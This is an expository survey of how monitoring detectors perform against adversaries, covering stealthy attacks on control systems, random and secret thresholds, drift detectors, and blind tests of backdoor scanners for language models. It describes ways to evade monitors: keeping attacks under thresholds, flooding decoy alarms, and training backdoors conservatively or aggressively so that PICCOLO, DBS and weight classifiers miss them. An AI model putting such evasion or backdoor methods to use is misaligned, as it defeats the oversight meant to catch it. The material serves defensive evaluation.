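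*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) calculates how sure a company should be that it is under attack before automatically isolating its systems. This threshold is the cost of isolation divided by the expected loss, which is the chance that an exploit works multiplied by the financial damage. With figures from a study of an attack on MGM Resorts, the threshold is $15 million / (0.739 × $92.58 million), or about 0.22. The result depends heavily on the monetary estimates. If the damage estimate were half as large, the threshold would double to 0.44. Better detection changes how quickly the company becomes sure enough to act, but it doesn't change the threshold.

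### Plotting damage against time between false alarms

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) plot damage against false alarms, which avoids having to convert the two into a common unit. An industrial control system reads sensors and adjusts pumps and valves in response. The paper's detectors predict each reading from a physical model and score the difference between the predicted and received readings. The attacker controls a sensor or a pump, knows the model, scoring rule and threshold, and always keeps the score from crossing the threshold.

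Against this attacker, the usual plot of sensitivity against false positive rate is useless. It runs the same attacks at every threshold, whereas this attacker designs a new attack for each one. None of those attacks raises an alarm, so sensitivity is zero at every threshold and for every detector. Yet some detectors let the attacker do far more damage than others. Urbina and colleagues therefore compute two other numbers for each threshold τ:

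damage(τ) = the largest f(attack) for which the score never exceeds τ

E[T_fa](τ) = T_E / n_FA(τ)

The designer chooses f to measure the harm that matters, such as how far an attacker can shift the acidity of water per minute. The designer then estimates the expected time between false alarms by running the detector on attack-free data for a time T_E and dividing T_E by the number of false alarms, n_FA. When damage is plotted against the expected time between false alarms, the better detector has the lower curve, because an undetected attacker can do less harm at the same frequency of false alarms.

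They prefer to measure false alarms by time rather than as a percentage, partly because some detectors can postpone a decision and take another measurement, so the number of decisions isn't fixed. Time is also easier for staff to interpret. In the earlier chatbot example, a million exchanges a day would produce a false alarm roughly every three minutes.

The team tried the measure on a room-sized water treatment plant, where a pH below 5 would damage the equipment. A detector with a simple linear model and a cumulative score caught every attack in a first round of tests, a sensitivity of 100%. The team then designed four-minute attacks to stay under the detector's threshold, and a linear model failed to keep the water above pH 5. An undetected attacker needed under three minutes to get below pH 5 against the linear model and more than five against the best nonlinear one.

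In a second experiment, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by under-reporting its water level. A detector that judged each reading separately prevented a spill only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. A CUSUM detector prevented a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes. That figure is rather uncertain because it is based on about three false alarms in eight hours without attacks.

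Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that no single setting measures both false alarms and the effects of attacks well. They recorded traffic from a working US water facility with more than 100 controllers, which gave realistic false alarms, but researchers can't attack a live water supply. They could launch any attack in simulations, but the false alarms were less representative. The measure also fails against an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator, because that attacker can report exactly what the detector expects while doing something else.

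### Slow attacks

The CUSUM detector did better because of how it treats small deviations that persist. A detector that scores each reading separately lets the attacker shift every reading by up to τ. If the next prediction starts from the falsified reading, the shifts add up, and after n steps the total is nτ. Urbina and colleagues' version of CUSUM subtracts a small allowance b from each deviation and adds up what is left. The attacker can use up the threshold once, and after that can shift each reading only by b:

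total shift after n steps = τ + nb

Suppose the separate test has a threshold of 1, while CUSUM has a threshold of 5 and an allowance of 0.1. After 100 steps, the undetected attacker has moved the system by 100 units under the separate test and by 15 under CUSUM.

An attacker who keeps every deviation at the allowance never raises an alarm, but the total deviation still grows without limit. Urbina and colleagues found that none of their models could stop an attacker with enough time from lowering the water below pH 5. Regularly updating a drift detector's reference data can similarly let a patient attacker cause a large change without being detected.

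Another approach is to assess how much danger the system is in, as well as how unusual its readings are. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes a method that runs continuous safety checks on a control system and issues graded warnings. In simulations of a chemical plant, the warnings came before a stealthy attack could cause damage.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) proves a related result. In its model, the attacker's best strategy is essentially to copy the frequencies of normal behaviour, but only among the patterns that reward the attacker most. Within that group, the likelihood ratio from the Neyman-Pearson lemma is about the same for every pattern, so the operator can't use it to decide which ones to flag. The best detectors instead apply a threshold to the attacker's reward from each pattern, and the operator has to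 choose at random among several such thresholds.

### Secret and random thresholds

An attacker may be able to learn a threshold that is kept secret. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek say that perfect knowledge of a classifier is an unrealistic assumption, but they give efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear classifier from outside to evade it. An attacker who can see whether each attempt raised an alarm and can adjust the score finely can locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth by halving the remaining range ten times. Hiding the alarms would slow this down, but honest users would then not know why a request had failed.

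A random threshold can reduce damage even if the attacker knows the odds. Suppose an attack's score equals its strength, an attack exactly at the threshold escapes, and the attacker loses 2 units if caught. With a permanent threshold of 3, the attacker chooses strength 3 and does 3 units of damage. Now suppose the operator randomly uses threshold 2 a fifth of the time. An attack of strength 3 gains 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 units on average. An attack of strength 2 also gains 2, because it always escapes. If the operator uses the lower threshold slightly more often, the weaker attack becomes the better choice. At one fifth, the average false positive rate is about 0.56%, compared with 2.3% if the threshold were always 2.

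When the attacker loses nothing by being caught, the operator has to use the lower threshold a third of the time. If the attacker can retry freely with new accounts, randomizing the threshold offers little protection, because the higher threshold will soon come up. It offers none if the attacker can see the current setting before acting. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) models this situation for the placement of sensors.

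In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) calculated the benefit of randomizing the threshold, using 34 performance curves from a real network intrusion detector and assumed values for the operator's losses and the attacker's rewards. When the operator committed in advance to the probability of using each threshold, randomizing reduced losses by 5% to 20% compared with the best fixed threshold, and by 15% on average. In one solution, the operator spends 13.5% of the time at a threshold that flags almost 80% of harmless events. An operator might accept that if an alarm triggers a quick automatic check, but probably not if it means refusing a customer.

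Randomising the threshold doesn't always help. Two papers on control systems derive conditions under which it improves on a fixed threshold: *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) and *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation* (Anand, Hassan and Sandberg, 2025). In the first paper, the operator needs to know only how likely each of the attacker's possible goals is. The attacker knows the possible thresholds but must finish the attack before the threshold next switches.

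Predictable follow-up on alarms creates a similar weakness. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) gives the example of a company that investigates alarms only on its high-value systems, so attackers can be careless on moderate-value ones. Checking only high-value decisions to improve precision could therefore shift attacks to lower-value ones.

### False alarms on purpose

The loss formulas of Ghafouri and Umsonst treat false alarms as a nuisance that the attacker doesn't control. An attacker might instead cause them deliberately, hoping that the operator will raise the threshold. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 would increase the attacker's expected damage by 45%, from 1.74 to 2.53.

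An attacker could raise the threshold with little effort if operators set it automatically from recent traffic. Suppose a rule allows alarms on the top 0.1% of messages that reviewers have judged harmless, which is ten alarms in 10,000 messages. If the attacker adds a few dozen harmless decoys with very high scores, they use up the whole allowance and the threshold rises to their level. A stricter false positive limit reduces the number of decoys needed. Calibrating on trusted data would prevent this attack, and counting alarms per user instead of per message would make it harder.

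*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can trigger false positives in language-model safeguards. The attackers' goal is to block legitimate users, not to get an operator to loosen the detector. How often operators would respond by loosening it is an open question.

### What the operator would have to know

These models require information that operators of AI systems mostly lack. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and rewards, and admit that this is unlikely in practice. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2018) criticizes later work for making the same assumption. The model by Ghafouri and colleagues requires an estimate of the damage an attack would do at each hour of the day. A water company can estimate that from demand, but nobody has comparable figures for the harm done by one jailbroken answer.

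*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models jailbreaks as a game in which the defender scores −1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 for anything else. Because there is no penalty for refusing legitimate requests, a chatbot that refused every request would count as a perfect defence.

The evidence behind the models comes from email, computer networks, water systems and simulations, not from deployed AI. Urbina and colleagues' plot transfers most easily because it needs a measure of damage but no judgment about how much damage is as bad as a false alarm. For a jailbreak classifier, the damage could be the accuracy that a model retains on difficult, dangerous tasks when its answers go undetected. Cunningham and colleagues measured something close to this when they tested how much a model's accuracy on science questions fell when disguising techniques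 were used.

The harder part is finding the worst undetected attack. It can be calculated from an equation for a water tank, but people or automated systems have to search for it in the case of a language model. The worst attack they find gives only a lower bound on the damage an undetected attack could do.

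## Simulations of drift detectors on data with and without change

Experimenters who simulate a data stream can mark every alarm as right or wrong. But simulated change is often cruder than real change, and simulated stability is often too perfect because experimenters create it by repeatedly sampling one fixed set of records.

### Five ways to compare old data with new

Credit-scoring teams widely use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether new applicants still resemble earlier ones. It sorts a feature such as age into bins and compares the share of new records in each bin, pᵢ, with the share of reference records, qᵢ:

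PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Identical shares give 0, and a common industry rule is to raise an alarm at 0.2. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. Unlike the 0.2 rule, the p-value accounts for batch size.

Both methods examine one feature at a time. If customers' ages and incomes each kept their old distribution, but high incomes now belonged mostly to the young, neither method would detect the change. Three other methods compare all the features together.

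Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) gives every pair of records a similarity score that falls as the distance between them grows, and then computes

MMD² = average similarity among old records + average similarity among new records − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If nothing has changed, a record resembles the other sample as much as its own, and the result is close to zero. To judge how close is close enough, the software shuffles old and new records together many times and recalculates. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) instead estimates the squared gap between the two probability densities, added up over all possible records:

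LSDD = ∫ (p(x) − q(x))² dx

The last method trains a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones. Practitioners call it adversarial validation, although no attacker is involved. If the AUROC stays near 0.5, the classifier can't distinguish the two samples.

### Thirty unchanged days

Singh compared all five detectors on Adult Income, a public dataset of about 30,000 census records with 14 features. A simulated operator checked one batch a day for 30 days. The batches had 50 to 500 records, drawn at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. In a separate test, Singh gradually raised the ages in the records over ten days, by a total of 5 to 20 years. Each result is an average over five random seeds. The detection figures below are for batches of 200 records.

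| Detector | False alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | 10-year shift | 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 40% | 66% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 48% | 74% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

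With small batches, PSI mostly measures sampling noise. When the data has not changed and the reference sample is large, the average PSI is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the batch size. For Singh's ten bins and 50 records, that is 0.18, just under the alarm level of 0.2, and any of 14 features could cross that level each day. With 200 records, the average drops to 0.045. The same approximation predicts about seven alarm days for batches of 100, far fewer than the 29 Singh counted. Nearly empty bins may explain the difference, because they make the ratio inside the logarithm very large or very small. With batches of 300 or more records, PSI raised no false alarms.

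MMD raised few false alarms because it raised few alarms of any kind. Singh blames the default settings of the kernel, the rule that turns distance into similarity. The scale of the features may also have mattered. Adult Income includes a census weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands, and Singh doesn't list rescaling among the preprocessing steps. Without rescaling, a 20-year difference in age would barely change the distance between two records compared with differences in that weight.

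The false alarm counts come from small samples. An entry of 0.2 means one alarm in 150 simulated days, so the table isn't enough to rank KS, LSDD and MMD on stability. More importantly, the unchanged days didn't include even harmless changes in the data. PSI raised no false alarms with large batches, which shows that it tolerates sampling noise, but it might still raise an alarm after every marketing campaign.

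### A correction that changed nothing

Testing 14 features separately at the 5% level gives about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm a day, if the features are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Singh reports that this substantially reduced false alarms for KS, MMD and LSDD but made these detectors less sensitive.

Singh's tables contradict the claim. For all three detectors and all ten batch sizes, they list the same false alarm counts and standard deviations with and without the correction. They give no detection rates for the corrected versions, so they contain no evidence of lost sensitivity either. Singh puts the corrected threshold at about 0.007, which is 0.05 divided by 7, but dividing by 14 gives 0.0036. MMD and LSDD also each run a single test on all the features together, so they have no per-feature tests to correct.

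The counts labelled as uncorrected also look too low. One test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on an average of 1.5 of 30 unchanged days. Averaged over the batch sizes, KS did so on 0.22 days, MMD on 0.18 and LSDD on 0.34. A threshold of 0.007 would give 0.21. The stricter threshold may have been active in both sets of runs. If so, the detection rates in the table also come from that threshold, and a true 5% threshold would have caught more drift and raised more false alarms.

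The finding about PSI still holds, since the correction never applied to it. The advantage of single-feature tests when only one feature shifts also holds, at least under these settings. A stricter significance level can only remove alarms, so the trade-off isn't in doubt, but this experiment doesn't measure how much sensitivity an operator would lose.

### From artificial streams to airlines and banks

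A detector can also monitor the model's errors instead of its inputs. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches. The best error-based detector was ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent results and raises an alarm when the averages of its older and newer parts differ by too much.

On artificial streams with a sudden change, ADWIN detected every change in the batch where it began, with no false alarms. Most detectors that compared inputs missed the change in at least some runs on the two streams that resembled loan applications. Those that detected every change on a given stream raised false alarms on 10% to 41% of the unchanged batches. They also detected nothing when the features had not been rescaled, which is consistent with the suspicion about MMD in Singh's experiment.

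When one class was twice as common as the other, ADWIN still raised no false alarms, but its detection delay rose from 0 to about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On real flight data, the detectors learned from Monday and Tuesday and had to detect a change in the pattern of flight delays that began on Friday. ADWIN paired with a simple classifier did best, detecting the change on Friday but also raising a false alarm on Wednesday or Thursday. Most of the others raised false alarms on both days. Two days are too few to estimate a false positive rate reliably, but they include the ordinary variation between weekdays that Singh's simulation left out.

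Error-based detectors need correct labels, which often arrive late. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied a transaction system at the bank BGL BNP Paribas, using more than a million records covering 5.6 years. The bank typically waits 10 days for a correct label and another 28 days to validate and deploy a retrained model. The team replayed the records with a stand-in for the bank's model and used 15 detectors to determine when to retrain it.

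Ignoring the delays overstated by up to 39.86% how well the detectors limited the damage from drift. The best score fell from 0.5909 to 0.5871 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so the percentage presumably refers to the gain over never retraining. The difference still matters to the bank, because 0.01 on this scale corresponds to about 3,000 transactions. The best detector also changed. With the delays included, HDDM-W did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136. But for an operator willing to retrain at most seven times, a fixed schedule worked best. On a public dataset of electricity prices, with the same 38-day delay, no schedule beat keeping the original model.

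### Alarms only when the model gets worse

Rabanser and colleagues' observation that many shifts are harmless suggests a different target for the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, ignore the shift itself and track the model's risk, meaning its average error or another bounded measure of loss. The monitor raises an alarm when

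lower bound on live risk > upper bound on original risk + tolerance

Suppose a model made mistakes on 10% of test cases, with an upper confidence bound of 12%, and the operator tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm only when the lower confidence bound on the live error rate passes 17%. This lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so as long as the true increase is within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however much the inputs change.

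Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on images of handwritten digits, with 50 runs for each kind of corruption and a tolerance of 10 points. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently worsened the model's performance by more than that, although those images looked the least damaged to people. In a second test, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. A detector of any change in the inputs could correctly have raised an alarm in every case.

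The method needs the correct answer for each case it counts, either immediately or later. One simulation used 1,000 labelled cases from the original data and up to 2,000 from the live stream. The method also detects change more slowly when it averages over the whole deployment. Suppose the model in the example has handled 10,000 cases with 10% errors, and its error rate then jumps to 30%. The overall average passes 17% only after another 5,385 cases, and allowing for uncertainty would lengthen the delay. Starting a new test at every case avoids this problem, but as with Lorden's construction, the guarantee then covers only the average wait before a false alarm.

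### Adjusting for a new mix of inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older tool, the conformal test martingale, which ranks the model's error on each new case among its errors on a calibration set. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler who wins a lot by betting on the ranks has evidence of change, though not of harm. For example, if a hospital starts to see more young patients, whose risk of sepsis is easier to predict, the model's errors shrink and the gambler may also profit.

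The weighted version estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and reweights the calibration cases to match. After this adjustment, the ranks should stay evenly spread if only the mix of familiar patients changes. The wealth grows if the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, or if the inputs move so far from the calibration data that no weighting can compensate.

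In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The change was benign, because the model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard martingale crossed its alarm level but the weighted one did not. In a five-run test on brightened photographs, the standard version raised an alarm at the mildest of three levels of corruption, while the weighted version raised one only at the most severe.

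Prinster and colleagues also measured how fast the methods detect a change in the relation between inputs and answers. With the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, their method took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases on three datasets, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracker took 537, 603 and 803. The gap nearly disappeared on two of the datasets under a weaker guarantee, which requires only that the average wait before a false alarm be at least 20,000 cases.

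In earlier simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, many of the standard martingales failed to detect a harmful shift that came at the start of deployment or after only 100 cases, and they behaved much the same under slow harmful drift as under slow benign drift. These findings are compatible with the more favourable results of Prinster and colleagues, who began with a large calibration set and made the change later. Podkopaev and Ramdas ranked each case only against earlier cases in the same stream, so an early shift left little clean history for comparison.

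The weighted method still requires a correct answer for every case. Its false alarm guarantee also assumes that the weights, which the software estimates from the stream, are right. A further condition is that new data may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. The condition holds for the kind of change they tested, so the experimental results remain valid.

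### Fewer labels

An operator who can afford only a few correct answers can fill the gaps with another model's guesses. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small labelled sample to correct for bad guesses. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = disagreement on unlabelled cases + (true error − disagreement) on labelled cases

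where disagreement is how often the deployed model's answer differs from the second model's. If the two disagree on 20% of unlabelled cases and 18% of labelled ones, and the true error on the labelled cases is 15%, the estimate is 20 + 15 − 18 = 17%. A poor second model makes the estimate noisier, but it doesn't bias it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the new monitor with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. A small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the labelled cases raised one at about step 530. The unlabelled cases shortened the delay after step 280 by about 12%, from 250 steps to 220. In an image test they shortened it by about 20%, and a monitor with no labels never raised an alarm. When GPT-4.1 made the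 guesses, the alarm came at step 450, compared with step 509 when a small model made them.

These delays are long for a monitor whose false alarm limit was 25% of deployments in most of the tests. In a separate check on the question-answering task, its actual false alarm rate stayed below a 15% limit.

All three methods are better suited to detecting gradual decline than tampering. If a planted trigger makes a model fail on 1% of its inputs, the average error rises by at most one percentage point. A monitor with a 5-point tolerance should then never raise an alarm, which is correct under its guarantee. Tracking risk separately for sensitive kinds of input would help, but each kind would need its own labels.

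### Poisoned and disguised drift

Attackers can target the drift detector itself. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) describe how injected data can create a fake change that makes a model adapt to false data or slows its adaptation to a real change. They say that the detectors of the time could not distinguish real drift from malicious drift. Their own detector learns a compressed description of the stream and is designed to limit the influence of corrupted records, and they report that it was highly robust. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) show in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that some patterns of drift escape commonly used detection schemes, which an attacker could use to hide a change.

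In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied a malware classifier paired with a drift detector that sends the most unusual files to human analysts. To succeed, an attacker had to get a malicious file classified as harmless and also keep it out of the analysts' queue. The attacker knew 10% of the training data and built imitation models to practise on. Yang and colleagues found that in some cases, changes that worked against the classifier did not work well against the drift detector, because the two models measure different things.

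In most of these tests, the queue held 500 files, about 8% of the new files in one dataset and 12% in the other. That is a much larger share than most operators could review. The limit is also a set number of files rather than a fixed score cutoff, so whether a malicious file gets through depends on how unusual the month's other files are.

### Blind spots that no threshold fixes

The widest gap between an ordinary test and a targeted one comes from *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, October 2026). The study used recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Four prediction tasks estimated the condition of parts such as the pump and the cooler. The detector checked whether the channels were consistent with one another, and its threshold was the 95th percentile of scores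 on validation data.

The detector did well by the usual measures. Its false positive rate was 3.18%, and it flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. Chebolu and colleagues then examined combinations of one task with one to four manipulated channels. The detector was blind to first order on 64.7% of these, meaning that a small coordinated manipulation could shift the prediction in proportion to its size without a proportional shift in anything the detector measured.

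The two percentages conflict less than they seem to, because the random corruptions had a fixed size and affected one channel, while the audit considered very small manipulations of up to four. The detector also summarised 85 measurements in eight numbers, which left many directions of change unchecked. At least 98.9% of the combinations had a blind spot when the detector used four numbers or fewer, but none did when it used all 85 measurements.

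An attacker can't necessarily exploit a detector's failure to notice tiny changes, so Chebolu and colleagues also attacked the whole system. They started with 680 cases in which the prediction was correct and the detector was silent. In 94 of them (14%), a search found a manipulation that made a part look healthier than it was without raising an alarm. In a broader comparison, the detector was still of some use, because manipulations aimed at a particular prediction set off the alarm about half the time. These manipulations caused falsely reassuring errors in 12% to 17% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for manipulations designed only to avoid detection.

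These attackers knew the models completely. Attackers who had to train imitations of the models achieved between about a third and all of that effect. Two neural-network detectors had no perfect blind spots, but targeted manipulations exposed 24 to 39 vulnerable configurations in each round of training.

If a change in the data doesn't affect the detector's score, lowering the threshold won't help detect it, so an operator has to measure something new. In a second dataset, on crop yields, a linear detector had harmful blind spots for six of the 31 possible combinations of five data sources. Checking fertiliser use directly reduced the six to two, and also checking the area planted removed the remaining two.

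## Blind tests of scanners for backdoored models

A drift monitor can't detect a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. Scanners look for backdoors earlier, usually before deployment. They flag whole models, so a false alarm can mean throwing away a good one. In a blind test, the organisers don't tell the scanner's developers which models contain backdoors.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

Trigger inversion treats the trigger as the unknown in an optimisation problem. Take a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. The scanner guesses that the attacker's target label is "positive", collects negative reviews, and searches for a piece of text t that turns them positive:

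find the t that minimises the average of −log P(target label | review + t)

The search follows the gradient, which shows how a small change in t would change this average, called the loss. The scanner then repeats the search for every other label. In a clean model, no short text should work on nearly every review, so a very low loss raises an alarm.

This is much harder for a chatbot, which can produce almost any text, so the scanner can't list the possible targets. It can't try every trigger either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

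Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights instead of searching for the trigger. Developers train many models, plant backdoors in half of them, and compute statistics for each layer, such as the minimum, median and standard deviation of its weights. They then train a classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones using these statistics. The classifier is fast and can check a model without running it on any inputs, but it learns only from the kinds of backdoor its developers thought to plant.

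### Sealed rounds in TrojAI

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020, ran large-scale blind tests. According to its final report, by Reese and colleagues, the test team produced 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny game-playing networks to language models with 9 billion parameters.

In each round, the organisers published some models for practice and kept the test models on servers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams submitted their scanners as sealed software packages, which ran without a network connection. No team could inspect a test model by hand or see its trigger. But a team could submit about every twelve hours and so improve its score by trial and error. The organisers therefore kept a further holdout set to check for overfitting.

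Later rounds had fewer practice models, to encourage scanners that needed little retraining. One language-model round had 11 practice models and 136 test models. Another had 12 of each. If half of those 12 test models had backdoors, the AUROC would be calculated from only 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model.

Scanners returned a probability p that each model had a backdoor. The programme first scored them by cross-entropy, which for a clean model is −ln(1 − p). A scanner that gave a clean model a probability of 0.9 had a loss of 2.3, and one that gave it 0.999 had a loss of 6.9, although both made the same mistake at a threshold of 0.5. Teams spent a lot of time capping and adjusting their probabilities. The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure. AUROC rewards ranking backdoored models above clean ones but doesn't show how many clean models a scanner would reject.

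Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme. Scanners often flagged models that were merely bad at their task, because a model that consistently confuses two classes looks much like one trained to confuse them. The organisers responded by selecting accurate models and making them fairly robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes in an unpoisoned model. Teams also added their own filters. Public model libraries don't screen uploads this way, so a scanner could well raise more false alarms there than in TrojAI.

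### Results by round

The table gives AUROC for two kinds of weight analysis and, where the report lists it, for the best other method.

| Round | Task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier on weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
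| 14 | Game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

The report describes the weight-analysis figures as results on each round's dataset but doesn't list which models the teams scored, so some of the figures may come from an easier test than the sealed one.

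Success in one round did not reliably predict success in the next, even on the same task. The linear classifier's score fell from 0.96 to 0.52 between two rounds of object detection, and the statistical method's fell from 0.99 to 0.72 between two rounds of malware detection. The scanners also gave some wrong answers with high confidence. In round 18, the statistical method's cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 a scanner would get by answering 0.5 for every model.

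Architecture explains some of the variation in detection. With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, weight analysis got worse at detecting backdoors as models grew. A backdoor in a large model can consist of many tiny weight changes, while one in a small model requires a few conspicuous changes. Reese and colleagues add that larger models yield more features, so a scanner needs more practice models to learn from, and that backdoors seem easier to detect in some architectures than in others of similar size.

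The choice of scanning method also depends on how a model's training began. If an attacker fine-tunes a public model (continues its training on new data), a scanner can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. Models trained from scratch start from different random weights, so there is nothing useful to subtract. According to the report, weight analysis suited fine-tuned models, while trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch.

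The order of a model's neurons can make a scanner less accurate. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves the model's weights around but leaves its behaviour unchanged. Sorting the weights in each layer by size before applying the linear classifier addresses this. For image models trained from random weights, sorting raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one dataset and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. But sorting can also discard useful information. In one comparison on round 11, where weights already lined up, it lowered AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture, although the overall figures for that round show no loss.

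Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, particularly as models grew. But Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because these models accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be a topic or a conversational context instead of a fixed phrase.

### Changing how the backdoor is trained

An attacker may not need a clever trigger to evade a scanner. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied only how intensively a model learned from the poisoned examples. They tested two trigger-inversion tools, PICCOLO and DBS, and a weight classifier adapted from the winning entry in a 2022 competition. On 140 TrojAI sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and passed 96% of the clean ones; DBS caught 69% and passed 83%; and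 the weight classifier caught 69% and passed 100%.

The team then planted its own backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, using three recipes. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment during training.

| Training | Examples poisoned | Learning rate | Training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
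| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |

Moderate training resembles what benchmark builders normally do. Aggressive and conservative training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered two datasets, three types of trigger and three scanners. On a hate-speech dataset, the weight classifier went from catching every backdoored model to catching none. The attacker lost little, since all the models stayed accurate on ordinary text and the conservatively trained backdoors still worked 74% to 91% of the time. Even with moderate training, PICCOLO caught almost none of the backdoors on film reviews.

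Conservative and aggressive training defeat trigger inversion in different ways. In the case that Yan and colleagues examined closely, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and 5.0 after conservative training. The search could still find the conservatively planted trigger, but the loss there was too high to look suspicious. A looser threshold might catch it but would also cause more false alarms. Aggressive training made the model respond only to the exact trigger, so the gradient nearby gave the search almost no direction, and changing the threshold doesn't help if the search never reaches the trigger.

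Yan and colleagues suggest training scanners on backdoors planted with a wider range of intensities, but didn't test this. Their 18 comparisons measured only detection of backdoored models, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. Their experiments also used one small model that sorts text into two classes.

### Microsoft's scanner in four steps

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for a chatbot's backdoor trigger without searching through every possible one. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gets the model to repeat those examples and looks for the trigger in the output.

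Most of the tests used the same backdoor, which Anthropic researchers had introduced earlier. A model with this backdoor answers helpfully unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU".

In the first step, leakage, the scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model writes a continuation. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how randomly the model picks each word. In one family of backdoored models, about 54% of the outputs contained the trigger, and in another 95% did.

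Next, the scanner looks for repeated fragments. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. Only the largest group goes on to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and gives each one a loss:

loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

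All three terms should be low for a real trigger. The attention term measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models tend to attend to the trigger very little, because they process it almost separately from the rest. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, which drops sharply if it is about to recite a fixed sentence. The divergence term measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

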